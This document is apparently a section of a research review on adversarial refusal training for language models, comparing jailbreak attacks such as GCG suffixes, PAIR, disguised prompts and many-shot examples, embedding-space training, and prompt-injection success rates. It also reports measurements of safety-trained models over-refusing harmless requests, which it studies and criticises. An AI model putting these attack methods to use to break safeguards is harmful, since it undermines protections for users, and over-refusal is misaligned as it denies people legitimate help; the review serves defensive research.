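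As models grow, the computation needed to attack them also changes by different amounts for different attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation attacks needed to reach a 50% risk of a harmful answer. Going from the 0.5-billion-parameter to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 multiplied the computation GCG needed by 19.8, from 24.3 to 482 trillion operations. For JailBroken, which uses ready-made ways of disguising a request, it grew by a factor of only 2.7, from 8.5 to 23.2 trillion.

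Each run of the larger model takes roughly 14 times as much compute, in line with its size. If most of the total compute went to running the target model, GCG needed about 1.4 times as many runs on the larger model as on the smaller one, while JailBroken needed about a fifth as many. The larger model would then be slightly harder to break with GCG and much easier to break with JailBroken.

Computation also measures how much adversarial training helps the defender. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. The increase was even smaller when the attack or its position differed from training. The defender did better with larger models, so the trend could eventually reverse, but it did not for any of the models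 tested.

### Five ways to alter an image

Image researchers face the same difficulty when they compare different kinds of perturbation. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained 50-layer networks on 100 classes from ImageNet and tested them against 32 attacks. The attacks covered five kinds of perturbation, each at six or seven strengths:

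| Kind | What ε limits | Range of ε |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest change to any pixel value | 1 to 32 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 150 to 4,800 |
| L1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 9,562.5 to 612,000 |
| JPEG | Largest change in the frequency values used by JPEG compression | 0.03125 to 1 |
| Elastic | How far a smooth distortion may shift parts of the image | 0.25 to 16 |

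These values of ε have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues chose ranges from attacks with little effect on training to attacks that greatly reduced accuracy or could confuse people. When they deliberately used mismatched ranges, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. They drew only conclusions that would still hold if the ε values were replaced by any others in the same order.

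Training against elastic attacks at a maximum ε of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other kinds. The loss appeared at every strength of the other attacks, so rescaling their strengths would not remove it. Training used random strengths from zero up to the maximum, and this mixing did not prevent the loss. The researchers were not confident that their search found the most damaging elastic distortions, so the models' true robustness to elastic attacks may be lower than measured.

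L2 and L∞ attacks are easier to compare because a ball in one norm contains a smaller ball in the other. For images with n pixel values, the L2 ball of radius r contains the L∞ ball of radius r/√n. These images have 150,528 values, so an L2 ball of radius 4,800 contains every L∞ perturbation up to about 12. An L∞ ball of radius 16, however, is only guaranteed to contain L2 perturbations up to 16, far below the smallest L2 strength tested.

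This fits the results. Compared with L∞ training at matching strengths, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against every other kind. But the nesting doesn't explain the gains against JPEG or elastic attacks. A tiny shift of a sharp edge can turn a black pixel white, so elastic perturbations don't fit inside a small pixel bound.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

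Some attacks on language models can also be measured by distance. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training uses PGD to search for small vectors that, when added to each embedding in a harmful request, make a harmful answer most likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The limit ε on each vector's length is the training radius. Someone who can only send text can't add these vectors, so any protection this training gives against text attacks is transfer from one kind of attack to another.

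The method is popular because it takes little compute. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) needed 20 passes through the model to make one training example, while R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needed 2,570. A training step with Mistral-7B took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2, although R2D2 also used larger batches.

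They tested 40 harmful requests. Besides GCG and PAIR, the attacks included a prompt with 64 examples of an assistant complying:

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| | Continuous | 17.5% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 85% |
| | Continuous | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| | Continuous, preference version | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |

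The preference version trains the model to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer and needs no ordinary instructions. The order of the attacks by number of successes is reversed between the two trained versions of Phi-3-mini. Against the first, PAIR succeeded on 16 requests and the 64-example attack on none. Against the second, PAIR succeeded on none and the 64-example attack on seven. A single scale of strength therefore cannot rank the two attacks correctly for both models.

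The training methods that protected against GCG also increased over-refusal by different amounts. The original Phi-3-mini answered 97.5% of 40 harmless requests, compared with 65% after continuous training and 90% after the preference version.

### A bound that falls with the training radius

Fu and Wang offer a theory of why this training works. They extend the in-context regression model behind the suffix-length theorem by adding a matrix W that converts inputs into embeddings. In training, the attacker moves the embedding of every example by up to ε. In testing, the attacker moves the original inputs of the last M of the N examples by up to ρ. The test error R then satisfies

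$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\left(1+M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius lowers the first term, whatever the number of attacked examples.

The numerator should apparently contain M² instead of M. In the proof, the labels of the attacked examples contribute one factor of M and their perturbations contribute another, but the published formula includes only one. With this correction, the attack enters the bound as (Mρ/N)², where Mρ/N is the share of attacked examples times the distance each can move. The correction doesn't change how the bound depends on ε. The bound has a single scale of attack strength only because the model allows a single kind of attack.

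As with the suffix theorem, a model can have a lower bound and still be useless. If W is held fixed, a very large ε shrinks every prediction towards zero.

The radius is also meaningful only relative to the size of the embeddings. Doubling both W and ε multiplies the sum in the numerator and the whole denominator by 16, so the bound stays the same. The trained model's predictions also stay exactly the same. An attack with a radius of 0.05 may therefore be strong for a model with small embeddings and weak for one with large embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set ε relative to the average size of each model's embeddings. A similar problem arises when the attacker perturbs a model's internal activations. To compare layers, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) limited the perturbation to a fixed proportion of the activations' size.

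### Six models at one radius

Fu and Wang's main experiments used a radius of 0.05 for six models. They measured the average success of GCG over five answers to each of 100 harmful requests, and usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's ordinary answers to those of Davinci003:

| Model | GCG success, original | GCG success, trained | Win rate, original | Win rate, trained |
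|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Training on embeddings protected every model against GCG but lowered their win rates by very different amounts. Vicuna's win rate fell by half and Mistral's by more than 80%, while Qwen2.5's fell by only 14 points. If 0.05 is an absolute distance, as the paper's formula implies, differences in embedding size might explain part of this variation, though nobody has tested this.

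The protection also varied between attacks of the same length. All the suffixes had 20 tokens, but on Llama-2 the training cut GCG's success rate by 17 points and BEAST's by only one point, from 18.2% to 17.2%. It raised the success rate of GCQ, a search that relies on queries to the target model, from 5.6% to 8.0%.

The theory favours embedding matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the spread of these values. Vicuna's win rate recovered to 65.1% and Mistral's to 29.1%, with GCG success rates of 16.4% and 7.6% respectively. But Llama-3.1's win rate fell further, to 29.7%. Fu and Wang also cut the weight on the safety part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 at the same time. That cut could by itself have made Vicuna and Mistral more useful, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the penalty.

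### Studies that vary the radius

Results at one radius cannot test the prediction that a larger radius gives more robustness. In an appendix, Fu and Wang tried seven radii from 0 to 0.1 on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Vicuna, models given ordinary continuous training rapidly lost usefulness as the radius grew, and the penalty slowed this loss. On Qwen2.5, ordinary continuous training was very sensitive to the radius. Fu and Wang describe these results as preliminary and show them only as graphs. The results are clearer evidence that a larger radius reduces usefulness than that it steadily increases robustness.

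Xhonneux and colleagues also varied the radius, on Gemma, but describe its effect in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they say that a larger radius goes with more robustness and less usefulness. In the appendix, they report that raising it from 0.0125 to 0.1 cut the GCG attacker's loss from 14.9 to near zero, which means GCG worked better, and raised the score on a test of general knowledge. These results therefore can't show whether a larger radius increases or decreases robustness.

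Across models trained at different radii, resistance to embedding attacks correlated with resistance to GCG at 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four models. PAIR's success on Mistral also shows that the correlation doesn't extend to every attack.

A related method perturbs activations inside the model as well as its embeddings. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 negative statements about personality, such as "I insult people", while an attacker pushed it to agree. The main experiments all used a perturbation radius of 6, so they can't show whether a larger radius gives more robustness.

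The training included no harmful requests, yet GCG and four other attacks rarely or never succeeded afterwards. Some of this protection may come from the model becoming more likely to refuse requests in general. The model refused 66% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 53% before training. Standard training of this type on harmful requests raised that figure to 99%.

The experiments that vary the training radius mostly test with text, so they don't give results for embedding attacks at each combination of training and test radius. Upward transfer does have a limit, since embedding attacks broke every trained model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested with no bound on ε.

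### Natural requests outside the ball

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set the training radius to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps. They argue that the more important gap is that a trained model may refuse a request with an optimised suffix but comply with the same request translated or put in the past tense. Embedding perturbations don't change the number of tokens, so even with an infinite radius, the set of perturbations doesn't include a translation with more tokens.

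They address this by using another language model to generate many natural prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer, then adding embedding perturbations to those prompts. They report considerably more robustness than earlier methods. *MixAT* (2025) also combines attacks, training on both altered text and altered embeddings, and reports that training on only one generalizes less well. Both results suggest that training on a wider range of attacks can help where increasing the radius does not.

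### Separating magnitude from kind and position

A difference between upward and downward transfer can be attributed to attack magnitude only if the rest of the attack stays the same. Durgule's image models meet this condition because only ε changed between tests. The Vicuna-13B that Fu and colleagues trained on 5-token suffixes also meets it, because every attack on it used GCG regardless of suffix length, so its failures at 100 tokens show a real limit on upward transfer.

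BEAST's higher success against the Mistral model trained on 30-token GCG suffixes is weak evidence about whether robustness to GCG carries over between suffix lengths, because the attack method changed as well as the length. PAIR's success after embedding training also reflects a change in the kind of attack. The failure against tokens at the start of a prompt reflects only a change in position.

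An attack's magnitude and kind can also interact. A transfer grid that covers only elastic attacks would show that training on strong distortions helps, but not that it reduces accuracy against other kinds of perturbation.

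## Choosing which attack strengths to include in refusal training

Within one family of attacks, such as suffixes found by GCG, a developer still has to choose a probability distribution over strengths, which sets how often training uses each one. For refusal training, the developer also has to choose a distribution for harmless requests, because the right response depends on the request and not on the attack.

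### An objective with two weights at each strength

Fu and colleagues minimise α times the refusal loss at one suffix length plus (1 − α) times the loss on ordinary instructions, which carry no suffix. Their formula extends naturally to several strengths:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{s}\Big[a_s\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta,s)+b_s\,L_{\text{help}}(\theta,s)\Big],\qquad \sum_s(a_s+b_s)=1$$

Here s is the attack strength, and s = 0 means the prompt contains only the request. L_refuse is the average of −log P(refusal) over harmful requests attacked at strength s. L_help is the average of −log P(good answer) over harmless requests with the same kind of addition at the same strength, such as a suffix of equal length.

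The weight a₀ keeps the model refusing plain harmful requests, and b₀ keeps it useful for ordinary work. For s above zero, a_s determines how much the model trains against attacks of strength s, and b_s determines how strongly training discourages it from refusing harmless requests that look like those attacks. Fu and colleagues' objective has only two weights above zero, a_m = α for the chosen length m and b₀ = 1 − α, so it does not train the model to accept harmless requests that look like attacks. The embedding-space training they analyse doesn't either, because it perturbs only the harmful prompts.

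A short calculation shows what happens when b_s is zero. Suppose a model ignores the request and refuses every prompt of strength s with probability r. Its loss at that strength is

$$-a_s\log r-b_s\log(1-r)$$

which is lowest at r = a_s/(a_s + b_s). Without harmless examples, the best value is r = 1, so the model can reach zero loss by refusing everything that looks perturbed. With equal weights, the best it can do is refuse half of both groups. Only a model that tells harmful requests from harmless ones can then bring both losses close to zero.

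The training weights don't have to match how often each strength occurs in use. If training on 20-token suffixes also protects against 120-token ones, the weight a₁₂₀ can be zero. The developer still has to test at 120 tokens to find out whether the protection carries over.

### Why harmless prompts must match the attacks

If refusal training includes attacks only on harmful requests, refusal is the correct response to every attacked example, so a model can get them all right by refusing every attacked request. Image training avoids this problem because the attacked pictures come from every class, and a classifier that gives them all the same answer gets most of them wrong. Image training would have the same problem if researchers attacked only pictures of cats.

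A matched harmless prompt removes this shortcut. For suffix attacks, the developer can append suffixes found for harmful requests to harmless requests. For prefills, the match is a harmless reply cut off at the same depth. For planted examples, it is a harmless conversation of the same length. Ackerman and Panickssery included something close to this last match, with ordinary conversations of 1 to 40 exchanges alongside attacks of 8 to 65 examples, and over-refusal fell.

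Few people need an answer to a request followed by twenty random-looking tokens, so refusing such prompts does little direct harm. Matched prompts are still worth including, because a model that has learned to react to the suffix may fail when the attacker moves the tokens or writes fluent text instead. Refusing role-play, long conversations and half-written replies does much more direct harm, because ordinary users send these often.

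Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) took the same precaution with a harm detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They wrapped both harmful and harmless training prompts in jailbreak templates, so the detector could not succeed by recognising the template.

### Plain harmful requests after training on attacks

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) offers the clearest test of what each group of examples contributes. It introduced WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts with responses, in four groups: plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless. The disguised prompts use two to seven tactics taken from real jailbreaks. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B base model, which had no earlier safety training, on general instructions plus different parts of this set:

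| Safety data added | Success of plain harmful requests | Success of disguised harmful requests | Refusal of disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training only on disguised prompts gave the model some protection against plain harmful requests, but it still answered about a fifth of them. Downward transfer to zero strength was incomplete because the developer had set a₀ to zero in the objective, and nesting gave no guarantee since the plain request is not one of the disguised prompts. Upward transfer was weaker still, as training on plain requests lowered the success rate of disguised prompts only from 71.0% to 57.5%.

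The last column shows the effect of b_s. When training included no disguised harmless prompts, the model refused more than half of such prompts in testing. Adding them to training kept that refusal rate below 3%, and attack success rose by only 1.5 points.

The gap on plain requests may be smaller for a model that already refuses them. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave harmful replies to 1.1% of the requests in ClearHarm, a set of unmistakably harmful prompts. Training only on jailbreaks lowered this rate to 0.1% or less. Training only on plain harmless prompts instead raised it to 6.8%, so a developer who gives all the weight to b₀ can weaken refusals the model already learned.

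### Hard attacks, random attacks and matched prompts

Gupta and colleagues also compared training on the hardest attacks with training on a broader selection. They gave the model 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 replies to each and had three judge models vote on whether each reply was harmful. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the share of its replies judged harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that drew both harmful and safe replies, and paired each with one of the model's own safe replies.

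One model trained on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. Two more models trained on the same prompts, alternating one for one with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The last column, calculated for this report, shows what the attack success rate would be if the original model refused additional jailbreak-like prompts at random until it refused as many harmless ones as the trained model does.

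| Training of the 8B model | Attack success | Refusal of jailbreak-like harmless prompts | Refusal of plain harmless prompts | Attack success with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 2.4% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 3.2% |
| Hardest half plus harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Random half plus harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 10.4% |

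For the hardest half, for example, the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 77.6% to 16.2%. Random refusals would have reduced attack success by the same factor, from 11.5% to 2.4%, which is only slightly above the measured 2.1%. Training this model on attacks alone therefore made it refuse much more often but barely improved its ability to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. When training also included matched harmless prompts, attack success was 2.5 points lower than random refusals would give.

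The 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model learned more from attacks alone. Training on the hardest half of the attacks cut attack success from 20.1% to 1.1%, while training on random refusals cut it to 2.3%. But training on the hardest half also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 14.3% to 90.0%. Adding matched harmless prompts to the training lowered that rate only to 66.2%.

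When training also included harmless prompts, using the hardest half of the attack prompts gave more protection on both models, while using a random half caused less over-refusal. This is the best available evidence on training with strong attacks versus a mixture, though difficulty here means how often a prompt broke the particular model, which is not the same as length. The hardest-half model also saw its prompts from hardest to easiest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from that of order, and each result comes from a single run. Adding harmless prompts doubled the number of training prompts, but the extra training probably doesn't explain the results, because a control model trained only on plain harmless prompts changed much less.

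Reinforcement learning also needs harmless prompts. According to *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), training on harmful prompts alone quickly maximized the reward and made the model's responses much shorter. Adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness gave a better balance between safety and refusal.

### Over-refusal that ordinary tests miss

A model can pass ordinary usefulness tests and still refuse many legitimate requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested Self-Reminder and RPO, two defences that add protective text to a prompt. With either defence, models refused fewer than 1% of questions in standard science, mathematics and coding tests, but their refusal rates on XSTest rose by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points, respectively.

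XSTest can also miss mistakes on harmless content. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang et al.) reports that, in tests with Gemma-2-9B, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only 1.3% of XSTest replies but 13.2% of replies to MMLU, a set of exam questions. The recovery-trained model refused 12.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 14.0% for the original model, so teaching a model to stop partway through harmful replies need not increase over-refusal. However, XSTest contains no half-written replies, so it would not detect a model that abandoned harmless replies whenever someone else had written the opening.

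Fu and colleagues' suffix results have a similar gap, because the ordinary instructions that their models kept answering fairly well had no suffixes. The low attack success rates could come from recognising harmful requests, reacting to strange tokens, or both. Reacting to strange tokens can't be the whole explanation, since the training also stopped DeepInception, which uses none.

### Four choices side by side

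No study has trained the same language model on adversarial suffixes in all four ways compared below. "Measured" means researchers tested the effect in refusal models, "images" means they tested it only in image classifiers, and "inferred" means nobody has tested it directly. The hours are for Vicuna-7B.

| Choice | Upward transfer | Downward transfer | Over-refusal | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
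| Strongest only | Good for suffixes up to 120 tokens (measured) | Mostly good for shorter suffixes, incomplete for plain requests (measured) | Higher than for a mixture when strength means difficulty (measured) | 20.4 hours at 50 tokens (measured) |
| Short only | Good after training on 20 tokens, poor after 5 (measured) | Good from 20 tokens to 5 (measured) | Depends mainly on matched harmless prompts (inferred) | 10.2 hours at 5 tokens, 13.8 at 20 (measured) |
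| Rising schedule | Can make training at a larger final strength possible (images) | Higher average accuracy from zero to the target (images) | Depends on the final strengths and harmless prompts (inferred) | About 15 hours (inferred) |
| Mixture | Limited beyond the trained range for prefills (measured) | Good for prefills and planted examples (measured) | Lower than for the hardest attacks alone (measured) | About 15 hours (inferred) |

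The 15-hour figure is the average of the published times for training at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, so it assumes equal use of all six lengths. Long suffixes may need more time than the published runs gave them, because the search ran for 150 steps at every length. A 50-token suffix would need 375 steps to give each token as many chances to change as in a 20-token suffix. If the search accounts for nearly all the time, the 50-token run would then take about 51 hours instead of 20.4. Matched harmless prompts add little time, since they can reuse suffixes the search has already found.

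Training on a mixture of attack strengths still requires choosing the strongest attack to include. Qi and colleagues trained on a mixture of prefill depths up to 100 tokens, and protection still declined at greater depths. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with one to ten planted examples, but this did not flatten the curve relating attack effectiveness to the number of examples. A mixture is most useful for covering weaknesses within and below its range, which matters for text because the set of attacks at a given strength doesn't include the weaker ones.

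A training schedule that gradually lengthens the suffixes should keep some short ones until the end, so that the model doesn't lose protection against them. Gupta and colleagues suggest that future work try a different schedule, starting with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks and gradually adding harder harmful ones.

### How the best choice depends on the weights

The numbers in this grid are invented to show why we can't pick a single winner from the table above. Each cell gives attack success, followed by the refusal rate on matched harmless prompts.

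| Training | No suffix | Short suffix | Long suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 6% / 6% | 8% / 30% | 4% / 39% |
| Short only | 2% / 3% | 4% / 10% | 30% / 14% |
| Rising schedule | 4% / 5% | 8% / 20% | 8% / 23% |
| Mixture | 3% / 4% | 6% / 12% | 12% / 17% |

Suppose the developer scores each model by

$$\text{cost}=k\times\text{attack success}+\text{harmless refusal}$$

where both rates are in percentage points and k is the number of points of refusal that the developer would accept to avoid one point of attack success. Attack success is the average over the strengths that attackers use. Harmless refusal is the average over all three columns, which gives 25, 9, 16 and 11 points for the four models, from top to bottom.

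| Situation | Strongest only | Short only | Rising schedule | Mixture | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix or a short one, equally often; k = 1 | 32 | 12 | 22 | 15.5 | Short only |
| All attacks long; k = 1 | 29 | 39 | 24 | 23 | Mixture |
| All attacks long; k = 2 | 33 | 69 | 32 | 35 | Rising schedule |
| All attacks long; k = 10 | 65 | 309 | 96 | 131 | Strongest only |

For the mixture with long attacks and k = 1, for example, the cost is 12 + 11 = 23.

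Leaving out the matched harmless prompts can reverse the decision. If the developer measured refusals only on prompts with no suffix, the values in the second row would be 10, 33, 13 and 16. Training on the strongest attacks would then look best, even though a model trained this way refuses 39% of harmless requests with a long suffix.

Gupta and colleagues' results for the 8B model follow the same pattern. Judged by their attack success and the refusal rate on jailbreak-like harmless prompts, the original model is best when k is below about 2.1. Training on the random half plus harmless prompts is best between 2.1 and 6.8, and training on the hardest half plus harmless prompts is best from 6.8 to about 11.6. Training on the hardest attacks alone is best only above 11.6. A more complete calculation would also count refusals of plain harmless prompts, which the attack-only models make far more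 often.

Expected robustness, the average used for image models, has no term for over-refusal, so it would favour a language model that refuses everything.

### What developers report

Developers' documents show the same trade-off in released models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers a wider safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless or borderline uses. Those classifiers are separate from refusal training, but setting them involves the same judgement about k.

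Developers less often report how attack success changes with the attacker's budget. In 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Anthropic gave success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts from 1 to 200. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks. VentureBeat found no results from Google or Meta that were broken down by number of attempts.

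The success rate after one attempt is not enough to predict the rate after many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because injections succeed quickly on some tasks but keep failing on others.

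Attack success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that an injection attack never succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. These tests vary the number of attempts instead of the size of each attack, so developers can't use them to choose which suffix lengths to train on. They do show that companies can publish how success rates change with attack strength instead of a single score.

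### An evaluation that would justify a choice

A useful experiment would test attacks both weaker and stronger than those used in training. If the training mixture contains suffixes of 10, 20 and 40 tokens, the tests could also use 0, 5, 80 and 160 tokens. A test at 30 tokens would show whether protection holds between the trained lengths. The developer should repeat some tests with another search method and with the tokens in another position, and report these results separately from those for changes in length.

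Search effort should grow with suffix length. At 25 steps per token, a 20-token suffix gets 500 steps and a 120-token suffix gets 3,000. The developer should also record the attack's success rate at intermediate steps, to show whether it has levelled off and what an attacker limited to fewer steps could achieve. Some searches for long suffixes should start from successful short ones with extra tokens added, which would reveal whether the model resists long suffixes or the search failed to find ones that work.

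At every length, the test set needs harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the attack format. The harmless requests should include both ordinary ones and ones that only sound harmful, since models can do well on one kind and badly on the other. A judge should check whether the answers to harmless requests are useful, because a vague non-answer is also a failure.

The training runs must differ only in which attack strengths they include. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) varied the amount of attack data but kept two harmless examples for every harmful one and drew refusals from the same 20 templates. Its harmless examples were plain queries, however, so a study of attack strength should also include harmless examples that match the attacks, in the same proportion for every model.

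The developer needs about 430 independent test requests per model at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% attack success rate and a 10% one, at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same requests for every model can reduce that number. The developer should also train each version several times, because adding test requests doesn't measure variation between training runs.

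Finally, the developer should choose the weights before seeing the test results, and use separate data to select models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) selected models by the harmonic mean of their scores on one harmful and one over-refusal dataset, then tested them on other datasets. A model that refuses everything scores zero on this measure, but would score 50% on an ordinary average. However, the harmonic mean fixes the trade-off between the two scores. On Gupta and colleagues' 8B results, it gives the original model 83%, the random half plus harmless prompts 80%, and the hardest half alone 28%. A developer who considers a successful attack several times as bad as refusing a harmless prompt should use an explicit k instead.
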